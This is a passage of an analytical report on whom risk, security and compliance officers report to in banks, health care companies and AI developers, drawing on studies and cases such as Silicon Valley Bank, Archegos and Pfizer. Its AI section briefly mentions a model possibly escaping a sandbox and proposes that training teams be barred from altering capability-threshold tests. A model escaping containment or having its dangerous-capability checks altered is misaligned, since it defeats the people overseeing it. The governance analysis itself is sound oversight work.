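*Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches* (2020), by Che-Wei Liu, Peng Huang and Henry Lucas, is the study most relevant to Microsoft's central direction. The researchers followed 504 American universities and colleges for four years and found fewer breaches at those that made technology decisions centrally. The difference was larger where computer systems were more varied, which fits Equifax, whose acquisitions had left it with a jumble of systems. But they measured who made decisions about technology, not who managed the security chief, and universities differ a good deal from software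 companies.

*The Association between Top Management Involvement and Compensation and Information Security Breaches* (Juhee Kwon, Jackie Ulmer and Tawei Wang, 2013) found that listed companies with a technology executive in the top management team were less likely to have a reported breach. This executive was typically a CIO, so the result supports including a technology executive in top management more strongly than it supports taking security away from the CIO.

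Julia Higgs and colleagues found a seemingly opposite result in *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (2016). Companies whose boards had a technology committee were more likely to report a breach between 2005 and 2014. Young committees accounted for most of this association, which weakened as committees became established.

The study closest to the question is Paul Steinbart and colleagues' *The influence of a good relationship between the internal audit and information security functions on information security outcomes* (2018). It found that security staff and internal auditors got on better where the CISO reported outside the technology department. Organisations where they got on better detected more security incidents and reported more weaknesses in their controls. The researchers reasonably interpret the higher numbers as better detection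 rather than more incidents occurring.

None of these studies estimates how much a company's breach risk changes when it changes whom its CISO reports to. Two distortions make this difficult to estimate.

Companies reorganise after breaches, as Equifax did, and this can make a CISO's high rank look like a cause of breaches when it is a result. Suppose 100 companies have equally good security, and the CISO reports to the CIO in all of them. Ten suffer a breach, and five of those ten then move the CISO under the chief executive. A researcher who compares the companies a year later will find that all five with a high-ranking CISO have had a breach, against five of the other 95. This may partly explain Higgs and colleagues' finding about young committees. Breaches can also lead to changes in management. Rajiv Banker and Cecilia Feng (2019) found that a breach caused by deficient systems raised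 the likelihood of a CIO's departure by 72%.

Companies with better security also detect more of their breaches. If two companies each suffer ten intrusions, and one detects eight while the other detects three, the company that is better at detection has the worse record. For 76 days in 2017, Equifax would have told any researcher that its dispute website had not been breached. It discovered the breach only after renewing a certificate. In 2023 the State Department discovered the Microsoft intrusion using logs that the British victims did not have.

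Both distortions tend to make a senior, independent CISO look worse than they are, so the favourable results from Kwon and colleagues are a little more persuasive. A third problem has the opposite effect, because a well-run company may promote its technology executives and also patch its software promptly, without either causing the other. A better study would follow the same companies before and after a change and use measures that do not depend on detection, such as how long they take to install urgent patches or how many expired certificates they have.

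Consultancies' surveys are more exact but less trustworthy. A widely quoted one, which PwC ran with two trade magazines for 2014, found that organisations where the CISO reported to the CIO had 14% more downtime from security incidents and 46% higher financial losses than those where the CISO reported to the chief executive. The respondents chose to take part and estimated their own losses, and the headline comparison did not adjust for size or industry. Many respondents had a personal interest in a more senior security chief, and consultancies that publish such surveys often sell security advice. The survey would have counted Equifax as a company whose security chief did not report to the CIO.

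## Risk officers and risk committees in banks

Researchers have much better data on banks than on companies' security chiefs. Publicly traded American banks describe their managers and directors in annual filings and have daily share prices. The financial crisis of 2007–2008 hit all of them at once, so researchers can compare how banks with different risk management arrangements coped with the same shock. In 2010, a new law forced some banks to set up risk committees they had not chosen to have, which provided a second test.

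### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

A bank's chief risk officer oversees limits on how much the bank may lend, trade or stand to lose, and raises the alarm when somebody exceeds them. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied whether it matters whom this officer reports to. Their sample was 372 American banks from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank's shares lost 38% of their value. They collected data on reporting lines for only 85 of these banks. Those 85 were mostly larger banks, and their shares lost 26% on average.

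The chief risk officer reported to the board at seven of the 85 banks and to the chief executive at six. Aebi and colleagues adjusted for differences in size, capital, lending and board make-up, and found that, compared with the remaining banks, returns were about 24 percentage points higher where the officer reported to the board and about 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive. An investment of $100 in an average bank in this group would have shrunk to about $74. The estimates imply about $98 for a similar bank whose risk officer reported to the board, and about $46 for one whose risk officer reported to the chief executive.

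These differences are so large that they are hard to believe. They come from only 13 banks, so one unusual case could change them a great deal. If one of the six banks had lost everything for an unrelated reason, that alone would have lowered the group's average by about 12 points. The result held up with other methods, but each test used the same few banks.

The study avoids one problem that affects research on security chiefs, because the researchers recorded reporting lines in 2006 and the crisis cannot have caused them. But a cautious board might insist on hearing directly from its risk officer and also keep the bank out of risky mortgages. To separate the effect of the reporting line from the effect of a cautious board, Aebi and colleagues needed something that had influenced reporting lines without affecting performance in any other way, and they say they had no valid candidate. Their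 result is therefore a reason to take reporting lines seriously, but weak evidence that changing one would protect a bank.

They also found that giving the chief risk officer a seat on the executive board made no detectable difference. Having a risk committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, but each meeting the committee held in 2006 was associated with returns about 5 points higher. On these figures, a bank with a risk committee did better than a bank without one only if the committee met more than six times a year, and the average committee met four times. Perhaps a committee that seldom meets lets other directors assume that somebody is watching the risks, or perhaps poorly run banks set up committees for show.

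### Rank, pay and expertise

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) provide stronger evidence on a slightly different question in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They scored 72 of the largest American bank holding companies, which owned 78% of the banking system's assets, on six features every year from 1994 to 2009.

| Feature | Average across banks and years |
|---|---|
| The bank has a chief risk officer or equivalent | 81% |
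| The officer is an executive officer of the bank | 40% |
| The officer is among the five best-paid executives | 21% |
| The officer's pay, excluding shares and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay | 31% |
| An independent director on the risk committee has worked in finance | 31% |
| The committee meets more often than the average one | 44% |

Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six features into one index, using a statistical method that weights them by how they vary together. The index measures the risk officer's standing and the committee's quality, but not whom the officer reports to.

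They compared the index with "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. Tail risk averaged 4.7%. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between banks) had tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower, depending on the method. On those worst days, its shares would fall by an average of about 4.4% or 4.1% instead of 4.7%. This modest benefit is much more plausible than a difference of half a bank's value.

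The study also provides better support for a causal reading. The 13.2% estimate comes from comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of the bank's permanent traits, such as a cautious culture. But a bank that becomes more cautious might cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli used the aftermath of Russia's 1998 financial crisis, when many American banks strengthened their risk functions. They predicted each bank's later index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions, reasoning that those banks' decisions would not directly affect the bank's own risk. The link between a high index and low tail risk remained.

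This test is helpful but not decisive, because banks of similar size also shared regulators and faced the same new banking law in 1999, and either could have affected their risk in other ways. Ellul and Yerramilli admit that the two explanations are very hard to separate. They claim only that changes in banks' appetite for risk cannot explain the whole result.

They also found that the banks with the worst losses in 1998 did not strengthen their risk functions more than other banks did, and had weaker ones in the years that followed. A bank that survives a bad year may decide that its methods worked. NASA and Boeing, by contrast, reorganised after their disasters.

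By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, so having one cannot explain which banks did well in the crisis. Lower tail risk and fewer bad loans in those years were mainly associated with having a risk committee that met often and included someone with experience in finance. Directors can make little use of a risk officer's warning if they don't understand it.

### What American law requires

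The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. Congress raised the committee threshold to $50 billion in 2018, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) notes. The requirement for a chief risk officer now starts at $100 billion. For banks of that size, the Federal Reserve's Regulation YY sets out the details:

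- The risk committee oversees risk policies for the whole company, meets at least quarterly and reports to the full board.
- Its chair must be a director who has not worked for the bank in the previous three years, and at least one member must have managed risk at a large, complex financial firm.
- The chief risk officer must have similar experience, oversees company-wide limits, and reports weaknesses and new risks to the committee.
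- The officer reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive, and the bank must set the officer's pay so that it encourages an objective assessment.

This double reporting line is a compromise between the two arrangements that Aebi and colleagues compared, so their result doesn't show how well it works. It keeps the officer close to executive decisions and lets the officer bypass the chief executive. It does not give the officer a veto over a particular loan or trade. In that respect, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal power.

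### When committees became compulsory

Dodd-Frank let economists study banks that adopted a risk committee or chief risk officer only because the law required it. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, by Balasubramanyan, Daniel, Haubrich and Naveen, compares these banks with banks that already complied, before and after the change. It also compares banks just above the law's $10 billion threshold with banks just below it.

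They ran 120 tests using five measures of risk. According to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the requirement was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of the tests, significantly higher risk in 14%, and no clear difference in the other 83%. Chance alone could produce a figure like 3%. The 14% is not good evidence that committees make banks riskier, because the tests overlap heavily. There is less evidence on chief risk officers than on committees, because too few banks were close to the $50 billion threshold for one of the two methods to work.

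Risk did fall after Congress passed the law, according to *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study. Banks also paid more attention to risk, but Drexel LeBow's *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* reports that this was unrelated to the new committees and officers. The cause may have been other parts of the reforms, such as stricter capital rules and regular stress tests, or bankers' memory of the crisis.

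Outside supervision seems to matter more. *Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2022) found that some large banks became riskier and more profitable after a 2018 law loosened oversight of them.

*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) compares banks that set up a risk committee before 2010 with those that did so once the law required it. The banks that set one up because of the law became no safer on any measure. The earlier adopters had smaller losses on their worst days, although their share prices moved more from day to day. They also had fewer bad loans when more of their committee members had expertise in risk. An increase in the share of such members from none to half was associated with a fall in bad loans equal to 0.25% of the bank's assets, compared with average bad loans of 0.5% of assets.

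Even voluntary committees did not clearly help in the financial crisis. Of the 61 large banks in the sample in 2006, 24 had a risk committee, and Stulz and colleagues found that these banks did no better than the others in 2007 and 2008. Their comparison counts a bank with an inactive committee as having one, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli's index gives such a bank a low score, so the two studies' results do not necessarily conflict.

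A bank that recruits experts to its board without being told to is probably careful in other ways too, so it is hard to tell whether committees work only in banks that want them, though that may be true. The compulsory committees also began work in fairly calm years. The period from 2013 to 2018 provided little evidence of whether they prevent rare disasters, just as 22 safe shuttle flights could not show much about NASA's reforms.

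### Why a committee might help without lowering risk

Banks make money by taking risks, so a good committee will not always want less risk. Suppose a bank has $10 billion in loans that pay too little for the chance of default. The committee notices, and the bank replaces them with equally risky loans that pay one percentage point more. The bank's measured risk stays the same, but it earns an extra $100 million a year, which it can use to absorb losses. Stulz and colleagues compared shareholders' returns with the risk they bore and found this kind of improvement among the early adopters whose committees had more expertise.

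A committee can also cause measured risk to rise. Directors who trust the figures may let managers lend more, and a committee that insists on better measurement may uncover risks that the old figures missed. Similarly, companies with good security can report more breaches because they detect more of them.

Stulz and colleagues also used interviews from 2017 with the chairs of 14 banks' risk committees. The chairs described regular contact with the chief risk officer without the chief executive present. They said they rarely disagreed with management about risk policy; their average answer was 1.7 on a scale where 1 meant never. The researchers think these committees monitored actively. They may be right, but the chairs were describing their own work, and few disagreements could mean either that people settled problems early or that directors seldom challenged management.

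All this assumes that the committee's job is to serve shareholders. A committee that helps a bank take more risks that pay well may be doing that job well while leaving the public more exposed. The Federal Reserve notes in its 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank that the objectives of boards and managers do not perfectly match the public's, and gives this as a reason for outside supervision.

### Silicon Valley Bank

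Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. Most of its deposits exceeded the government insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they became worried.

SVB's chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta, stopped performing the role in April 2022 and left in October, according to Insurance Journal's *SVB’s Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus in Fed Probe* (2023). Her successor, Kim Olson, took over in December. The bank spent about eight months without a working chief risk officer while interest rates rose sharply. Regulation YY's stricter standards applied to it for most of that time, starting in July.

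The warnings had started long before the vacancy. The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank had broken its own long-term limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, the month Izurieta stepped back, the bank responded to a breach by changing its model's assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits. This reduced the measured risk without changing what the bank owned. Over the same period, the bank removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates.

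From July the bank also repeatedly failed its own test of whether it would have enough cash in a crisis. Managers slowly arranged more funding and made the test's assumptions less cautious. They did not properly highlight the problem in their reports to the board until November. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, and not on any measure of risk.

A chief risk officer might have objected to the new assumptions in April. But the bank had been breaking its limits for about five years before the vacancy, so having someone in the post had not been enough to prevent breaches. The larger problem was that managers could respond to a breach by changing how they measured the risk. A rule that only the risk committee could approve such a change would have made this harder, at least if the committee understood the model.

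The bank did have a risk committee. *Is Deference to Risk Committees Hazardous?* (Today's General Counsel, 2023) reports that Signature Bank and First Republic, which collapsed the same spring, had them too. JPMorgan Chase had both a committee and a chief risk officer when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012, according to *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (Bank Director, 2012).

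The Federal Reserve's supervisors had also identified problems at the bank, which had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In May 2022 they told the bank that its risk-management programme was "not effective". They then spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing the problems, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

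On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, the day regulators closed the bank. Olson had started her job at most about three months earlier, too late to change much.

The Federal Reserve staff who wrote the 2023 review were partly judging their colleagues, and they were fairly hard on them, which makes the account more credible. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve said it had hired an outside firm to review Silicon Valley Bank's failure again, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *Independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure to be conducted* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* names the firm as Starling and describes the first review as quick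 and limited in scope.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Silicon Valley Bank changed its measurements, whereas staff at Credit Suisse did too little about alarming ones. Archegos Capital Management, a firm that invested one family's fortune, used money from several banks to make huge bets on the shares of a few companies. When those shares fell in March 2021, Archegos could not pay what it owed, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. The bank's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate and published the firm's report that July.

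Two teams at Credit Suisse monitored Archegos. One sat inside the business that served hedge funds, and its head had previously worked in sales and handled the Archegos account. The other was a credit risk team in the chief risk officer's department, outside that business. Both teams knew that Archegos was exceeding its limits. In the spring of 2020, the bank's estimate of what it could lose if Archegos defaulted rose to more than ten times the limit.

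Credit Suisse staff raised concerns about Archegos before it defaulted. A committee of senior managers responsible for reviewing risky clients discussed Archegos in September 2020, but not again until March 2021. Risk staff wanted Archegos to accept terms that would require more collateral as its bets became larger and more concentrated. Archegos kept putting off the discussion, and the bank allowed the delays. In the weeks before the default, Credit Suisse paid Archegos $2.4 billion under the existing terms because the shares it had bet on were still rising.

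The Paul, Weiss report blamed people rather than missing controls, since the bank's systems had identified the danger. Staff in the business and the risk department failed to act on the breaches or report them to senior enough managers. The chief risk officer apparently did not learn how serious the problem was until days before the default.

The embedded team was weak because its head had a history with the client and worked in the unit that earned the fees. The credit risk team had an independent reporting line and an accurate number, but it still negotiated for months. OpenAI's responders similarly diagnosed the problem correctly on 27 June 2026 but let the evaluation continue. At Credit Suisse, a limit breach led to discussions, but nobody had to stop new trades in the meantime. If the bank had barred Archegos from adding to its positions until it was back within its limits, the business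 would have had a reason to settle the matter quickly.

Credit Suisse's chief risk officer and the head of its investment bank left within weeks of Archegos's default. The bank disciplined 23 people, dismissed nine, and later gave up most of its business with hedge funds. In March 2023 customers lost confidence in the bank after a series of scandals and losses, and UBS took it over. The Archegos loss was one of several causes, so the collapse is not a fair test of the changes the bank made in 2021.

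### How far this applies to AI developers

AI developers have no measure like a share price that shows every day how dangerous a model is. Credit Suisse's staff could say that one client was more than ten times over its limit, but a safety researcher who thinks a model may escape from a sandbox can rarely put a reliable number on the chance or the damage. Disagreements then depend more on judgement, and managers can more easily dismiss a warning as one person's opinion. The standing of the person who gives the warning therefore probably matters more at an AI developer than at a bank, although no study has tested this.

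Developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but these leave more room for interpretation than a limit in dollars, as OpenAI's partial halt to work on Astra showed. Silicon Valley Bank found room for interpretation even in a numerical limit. Developers could adopt the principle that the Columbia investigators recommended to NASA, that the people with a deadline should not decide what counts as an anomaly. The team training a model would then not be allowed to change the test for whether the model has crossed a threshold.

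Banks also have government supervisors who know them well. By 2021 a team of about 20 people supervised Silicon Valley Bank, and regulators can read a risk committee's minutes and question its chair. AI developers in the United States have no comparable supervision. Since compulsory committees did not make banks measurably safer even with supervisors, a developer's committee may achieve less without them. But banks were already heavily supervised when the law added committees, so there may have been less left to improve, and a developer that starts with hardly any oversight could gain more.

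Banks and AI developers also differ in who is harmed when they take too much risk. A bank's shareholders usually lose money first, which gives its directors some reason of their own to be careful. Hugging Face and the other victims of the 2026 break-ins were outsiders. A risk committee that considers only harm to its own company would undervalue harm to outsiders, which is a good reason for OpenAI's commitment that its directors will set shareholders' interests aside on safety questions.

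The findings about expertise and frequent meetings should apply most easily to AI developers, because they don't depend on anything specific to banking. A developer could put somebody on its committee who can read an evaluation report critically, have the committee meet more than once a quarter, and let the head of safety speak to it without the chief executive present. It would also have to protect the committee's time. The bank committee chairs Stulz and colleagues studied said regulatory matters took up about half of their meetings, which left less time for new risks. A law that prescribed in detail what an AI developer's committee must discuss could have the same effect.

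## Compliance officers and the legal department in US health care

American regulators require a large bank's chief risk officer to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. In health care, officials have focused more on whom a compliance officer should not report to. A compliance officer is the executive responsible for preventing, finding and correcting breaches of the law and company rules. Many companies put this officer under the general counsel, their most senior lawyer, as Equifax put its security chief in the legal department. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose office investigates fraud against public health insurance, has long advised against this arrangement. The Justice Department, which prosecutes the same companies, lets them decide where to put the compliance officer.

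### Why the two jobs conflict

Suppose a hospital's billing staff find that they charged Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, twice for some blood tests. The compliance officer wants to search several years of claims, work out what the hospital owes and tell the government. The general counsel knows that the search will produce evidence for a possible lawsuit, and may prefer a narrower search or a reading of the rules that reduces what the hospital owes. Both are doing their jobs properly, but if the compliance officer reports to the general counsel, the chief executive may hear only the lawyer's view.

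The law has intensified this conflict. Health care companies must now look for and report overpayments, as Boozang and Glynn (2018) explain in *The Role and Place of Compliance Within Life Sciences*, so compliance officers do work that government investigators used to do. A forum for the drug industry's compliance staff paid for their paper but did not control its content. Joseph Burke, a law professor and compliance officer, describes a harder case, in which the compliance officer wants to disclose a possible violation and the general counsel would rather keep quiet until there is more evidence or the matter goes away. Burke thinks the chief executive should hear both arguments.

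### Pfizer's second agreement

In September 2009 the drug company Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion over its marketing. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Largest Health Care Fraud Settlement in Its History*, Pfizer had promoted Bextra, an anti-inflammatory drug, for uses and doses that the Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve because of safety concerns. Of the total, $1.3 billion was for a criminal case in which a subsidiary agreed to plead guilty to a felony. The other $1 billion settled civil claims that Pfizer had illegally promoted Bextra and three other drugs, and had paid kickbacks to health care providers to prescribe its products. Pfizer admitted some improper promotion of Zyvox, an antibiotic, but denied the rest of the civil claims.

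Pfizer had already settled a different case in 2004 and signed a corporate integrity agreement, a contract in which a company accepts obligations and the inspector general's oversight for several years. Michael Loucks, the acting US attorney in Massachusetts, said that while Pfizer was negotiating with his office over a newly acquired subsidiary, it was breaking the same laws elsewhere in its business. By 2009 Pfizer had a chief compliance officer, but the general counsel oversaw the compliance programme.

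The second agreement, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2009), changed that for five years:

- The chief compliance officer had to belong to senior management and report directly to the chief executive.
- The officer could not be the general counsel or the chief financial officer, or work under either of them.
- The officer had to report to the board's audit committee at least quarterly, and could go to it at any time.
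- Pfizer had to tell the inspector general within five days if it replaced the officer or did anything that would affect the officer's ability to do the job.

The five-day rule made it harder to sideline the officer quietly, and would be a useful protection for a head of safety at an AI developer. The agreement's job description for the officer does not include a right to stop a marketing campaign.

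Each director on the audit committee also had to sign an annual resolution stating that the committee had made a reasonable inquiry and believed the compliance programme was effective. If the committee could not conclude this, it had to explain why in writing. If Boeing's directors had been required to sign such a statement, they would have had a personal reason to answer Ed Pierson's letter about the 737 factory.

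Lewis Morris, the inspector general's chief counsel, said the new reporting line should remove conflicts of interest and stop Pfizer's lawyers from reviewing or editing the reports to the government that the agreement required, according to the ABA Journal's *Pfizer GC Loses Compliance Chief Role Under $2.3B Drug Marketing Settlement*. Neither reason amounts to a finding that the lawyers' oversight had caused the illegal marketing. The investigation began with whistleblowers' lawsuits, and six whistleblowers received a total of more than $102 million. The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement what the compliance staff knew about the Bextra campaign or whether any of them could have stopped it.

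In August 2012 Pfizer settled another investigation, into its dealings with doctors and officials abroad, according to Arnold & Porter's *Pfizer’s FCPA Settlement Provides Important Lessons for the Medical Products Industry* (2012). Under that settlement the compliance chief still reported to the chief executive, but compliance heads in individual business units could report through either the compliance chief or the general counsel. Settlements often come years after the conduct they cover, so this one does not show that the 2009 reform failed. Any improvement would be equally hard to attribute to the new reporting line, because Pfizer adopted it together with annual certifications by business managers and closer monitoring of its sales staff.

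### What the two agencies ask for

The HHS Office of Inspector General has become firmer about separating compliance from legal and finance. In 2003 it told drug manufacturers, in a footnote to its guidance, that putting compliance under the general counsel or the finance chief was "generally not advisable", at least where a company was big enough to separate them. In November 2023 it published guidance for the whole health care industry. Under that guidance, the compliance officer should report either to the chief executive, with independent access to the board, or directly to the board. The officer should not lead or report to the legal or financial functions, give legal or financial advice, or supervise anyone who does.

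The inspector general's 2023 guidance also advises against giving compliance officers operational duties such as billing, because they would have to check their own work. Whenever possible, compliance should be the officer's only job. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would not meet this standard if the company's chief science officer still holds the post, as seems likely.

However, the inspector general wants the officer to work closely with the legal, audit and security departments. The officer should also be able to see any relevant record and interview anyone connected with the company. NASA's safety staff, by contrast, depended on the shuttle programme for information.

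This guidance is voluntary. Kusserow (2023) says in *Compliance Officers Should be Independent of Legal Counsel* that lawyers oversee the compliance officer in 15% of organisations. The arrangement is much more common across American business. Burke cites 2024 figures from BarkerGilmore, a recruitment firm, showing that 53% of compliance chiefs at public companies reported to the general counsel and 30% to the chief executive.

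The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) helps prosecutors judge companies under investigation in any industry. It accepts that compliance might sit in the legal department, in a business unit or on its own, and tells prosecutors to ask why the company chose its arrangement. Other questions test how the arrangement works:

- How often do compliance staff meet directors, and are senior managers in the room?
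- How do their pay and rank compare with those of other departments?
- Has the company refused their requests for money or staff, and on what grounds?
- Can they get the data they need without delay?
- Has the company stopped or changed a deal because of their concerns?

The question about deals is the most revealing because a company needs a real example to answer it well. Zico Kolter gave that kind of example when he testified that OpenAI's safety committee had asked for delays to two models. A company can't answer these questions well just by redrawing its organisation chart, although much depends on the prosecutor's judgement.

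The department announced a new policy on corporate criminal cases in March 2026, but its 2024 guidance still shapes how prosecutors assess compliance, according to Mondaq's *Despite reduced enforcement strong compliance programs remain essential*. The two agencies probably differ partly because the inspector general oversees one heavily regulated industry, while prosecutors assess businesses of every kind and size.

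### The case for the general counsel

Michele DeStefano, a law professor at the University of Miami, gives the fullest defence of keeping compliance under the general counsel in The Practice's *The Chief Compliance Officer* (2016). She interviewed 70 general counsels and compliance officers at large listed companies. Her sample was not random, and she offers her conclusions as hypotheses.

Her most persuasive argument is that a separate compliance department may have less influence than the legal department. General counsels took decades to become some of the most powerful executives in American companies. A company that separates compliance often promotes one of the general counsel's deputies to run a small new department, and the chief executive may keep listening to the general counsel. Colleagues may also stop confiding in a compliance officer they see as a police officer. Ben Heineman,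 a former general counsel of General Electric, similarly argued in 2010 that a respected "lawyer-statesman" should manage both legal and compliance.

Burke replies that few general counsels have the standing Heineman had in mind, or the expertise to run a compliance programme. The argument from influence also holds only if the general counsel uses that influence on the compliance officer's behalf. Boozang and Glynn point out that general counsels now help to design business strategy. A compliance officer who thinks the strategy is illegal might then have to say so to a boss who helped design it.

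Attorney–client privilege lets a company keep communications with its lawyers confidential if their main purpose is legal advice. Many lawyers value this because it allows a company to investigate itself without creating records that its opponents could use against it. Some of them suspect that government agencies favour separating compliance from the legal department because doing so weakens the privilege.

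DeStefano thinks separating compliance from the legal department might strengthen attorney-client privilege. If one department handles both legal advice and compliance, a court may decide that a memo was about compliance rather than legal advice and order the company to hand it over. If a separate compliance officer writes to the lawyers, the company can more easily show that the officer wanted legal advice. Compliance officers can also hire outside lawyers, and one told DeStefano that they often did so to help keep their work privileged.

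If she is right, privilege is a poor reason for putting compliance under the general counsel, but separating the two departments is also less likely than its supporters hope to make companies more open. The same reasoning applies to incidents at AI developers. CrowdStrike assisted OpenAI's outside lawyers after the Hugging Face intrusion, and any company can make a similar arrangement wherever its incident responders sit. However, lawyers may then decide which findings reach the engineers who could learn from them.

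Defenders also want a single channel for investigations and advice. Two departments might interview the same witnesses, keep information from each other or give the board contradictory recommendations, and a compliance officer working alone might misjudge a question of law. A company can reduce these risks by deciding in advance who leads which kind of investigation. Boozang and Glynn expect lawyers to direct some large investigations in any case. Contradictory recommendations may even be useful to a board, since directors ought to know when the lawyer and the compliance officer disagree.

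### What the studies measured

No published study seems to have tested whether misconduct falls when a company moves its compliance officer out of the legal department. Boozang and Glynn found no "definitive empirical resolution" in 2018, and the closest research since then concerns slightly different questions.

Aier, Hopkins and Shirley (2024), in *An examination of legal risk*, studied companies whose chief legal officer is also the corporate secretary, the officer who organises the board's meetings and records. These companies had fewer shareholder lawsuits, regulatory violations and penalties, mainly where a high proportion of directors were independent. Aier and colleagues think this is probably because the lawyer brings information to the board and independent directors use it. This is some evidence for giving an executive close contact with an independent board, and against the idea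 that powerful lawyers are bad for compliance. But it does not show whom a compliance officer should report to. The Association of Corporate Counsel, which represents in-house lawyers, supported the research.

*To control or to compromise?* found that companies with higher-ranking compliance chiefs were more likely to have violated the US law against bribing foreign officials. The researchers suggest that promoting the compliance chief may make a company more willing to take legal risks. It seems at least as likely that companies with a high risk of bribery, or a recent scandal, promote their compliance chiefs. The study also found that auditors charged companies with higher-ranking compliance chiefs more, even when there had been no violation, which would make sense if those companies were riskier to begin with. Research on security chiefs has the same problem separating cause from effect.

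Rosen, Parker and Nielsen, in *The Framing Effects of Professionalism*, used a questionnaire to compare companies where a lawyer ran compliance with companies where somebody else did. Lawyer-led companies felt more at risk of legal trouble and relied on manuals and training. Those with a compliance specialist had fuller systems, but Rosen and colleagues judged these to be mostly formal and probably symbolic. The study grouped companies by the officer's profession, so a company with a lawyer in charge would count as lawyer-led even if its compliance department was independent. The data are also self-reported.

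Boozang and Glynn cite another study that found in-house lawyers did about 25% less to reduce corporate fraud when they had large shareholdings or options. Compliance officers paid in shares might be affected in the same way, so changing how they are paid could matter as much as changing who they report to.

Opinion surveys are easier to find, but they conflict:

| Survey | Result | Reason for caution |
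|---|---|---|
| SCCE's *Should Compliance Report to the General Counsel?* (2013) | 80% of more than 800 respondents opposed having compliance report to the company's lawyers | Compliance professionals were judging their own independence |
| LRN, 2015 | Among programmes reporting to the chief executive, those led by a combined general counsel and compliance chief scored as more effective | LRN sells compliance services |
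| Corporate Compliance Insights, 2025 | 27% of compliance officers under the legal department called that arrangement ineffective, more than double the rate for any other | Measures satisfaction, not misconduct |

Governance Intelligence's *Two hats better than one for ethics and compliance outcomes, says LRN* (2015) describes the result, and Burke gives the figures for 2025. Mont (2015) reported that LRN's finding might not mean the combined role was inherently better. A chief executive may simply give both jobs to a general counsel who is already unusually capable.

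The inspector general bases its guidance on more than 25 years of monitoring corporate integrity agreements, along with enforcement cases and industry comments. This experience is valuable, but much of it comes from companies that were already in trouble. If its staff investigated 20 fraudulent companies and found that the compliance officer worked for the general counsel in 12 of them, they would still need to know how common that arrangement was among honest companies. If it was 60% there too, the reporting line would not help explain the fraud. Companies may also behave better after a settlement because they fear a second prosecution.

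As with the three lines model, the popularity of separate compliance departments is weak evidence that they work better. One general counsel told DeStefano that several early compliance departments came out of settlements after a scandal, and that once enough large companies had one, "it starts to look like a best practice." A health care company still has good reason to follow the inspector general's advice, since it may have to negotiate with that office. Boozang and Glynn, who strongly favour independent compliance officers, conclude that separation from the legal department is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence but makes it more likely, and the available evidence does not justify a stronger claim.

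## Rules and proposals for AI developers

The inspector general advises health care companies not to let compliance officers do the work they are supposed to check. The European Union has written a similar principle into its guidance for AI developers. American rules let developers decide whether to separate the two roles. California's law deals mainly with what developers must publish and report, and the White House's voluntary accord deals mainly with controls, audits and board review.

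### Four responsibilities in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to things like public health, safety or fundamental rights. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. The Code's safety and security chapter asks companies to assign four responsibilities.

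| Responsibility | What it covers | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages systemic risk | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks, and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risks, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the owners, and conducting risk assessments | At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer |
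| Assurance | Telling the board whether these arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

This is close to the three lines model, but stricter about one person holding two roles. Under the Code, the executive who monitors risk "must not also be responsible" for core activities that may produce it, such as research and product development. Small and medium-sized companies have a lighter version without this restriction.

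The restriction is one of several conditions, and the Code presumes that a company meeting all of them has defined its responsibilities properly. A company that fails to meet one loses that presumption, but it can still argue that another arrangement suits its structure.

Under the Code, boards should also check whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Including computing power is sensible, because Jan Leike's team at OpenAI complained of a shortage of it.

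### A joint head of research and safety

A developer might put one executive in charge of both training models and testing whether they are dangerous, much as OpenAI did when it appointed a vice president of research and safety. The developer can defend this in several ways.

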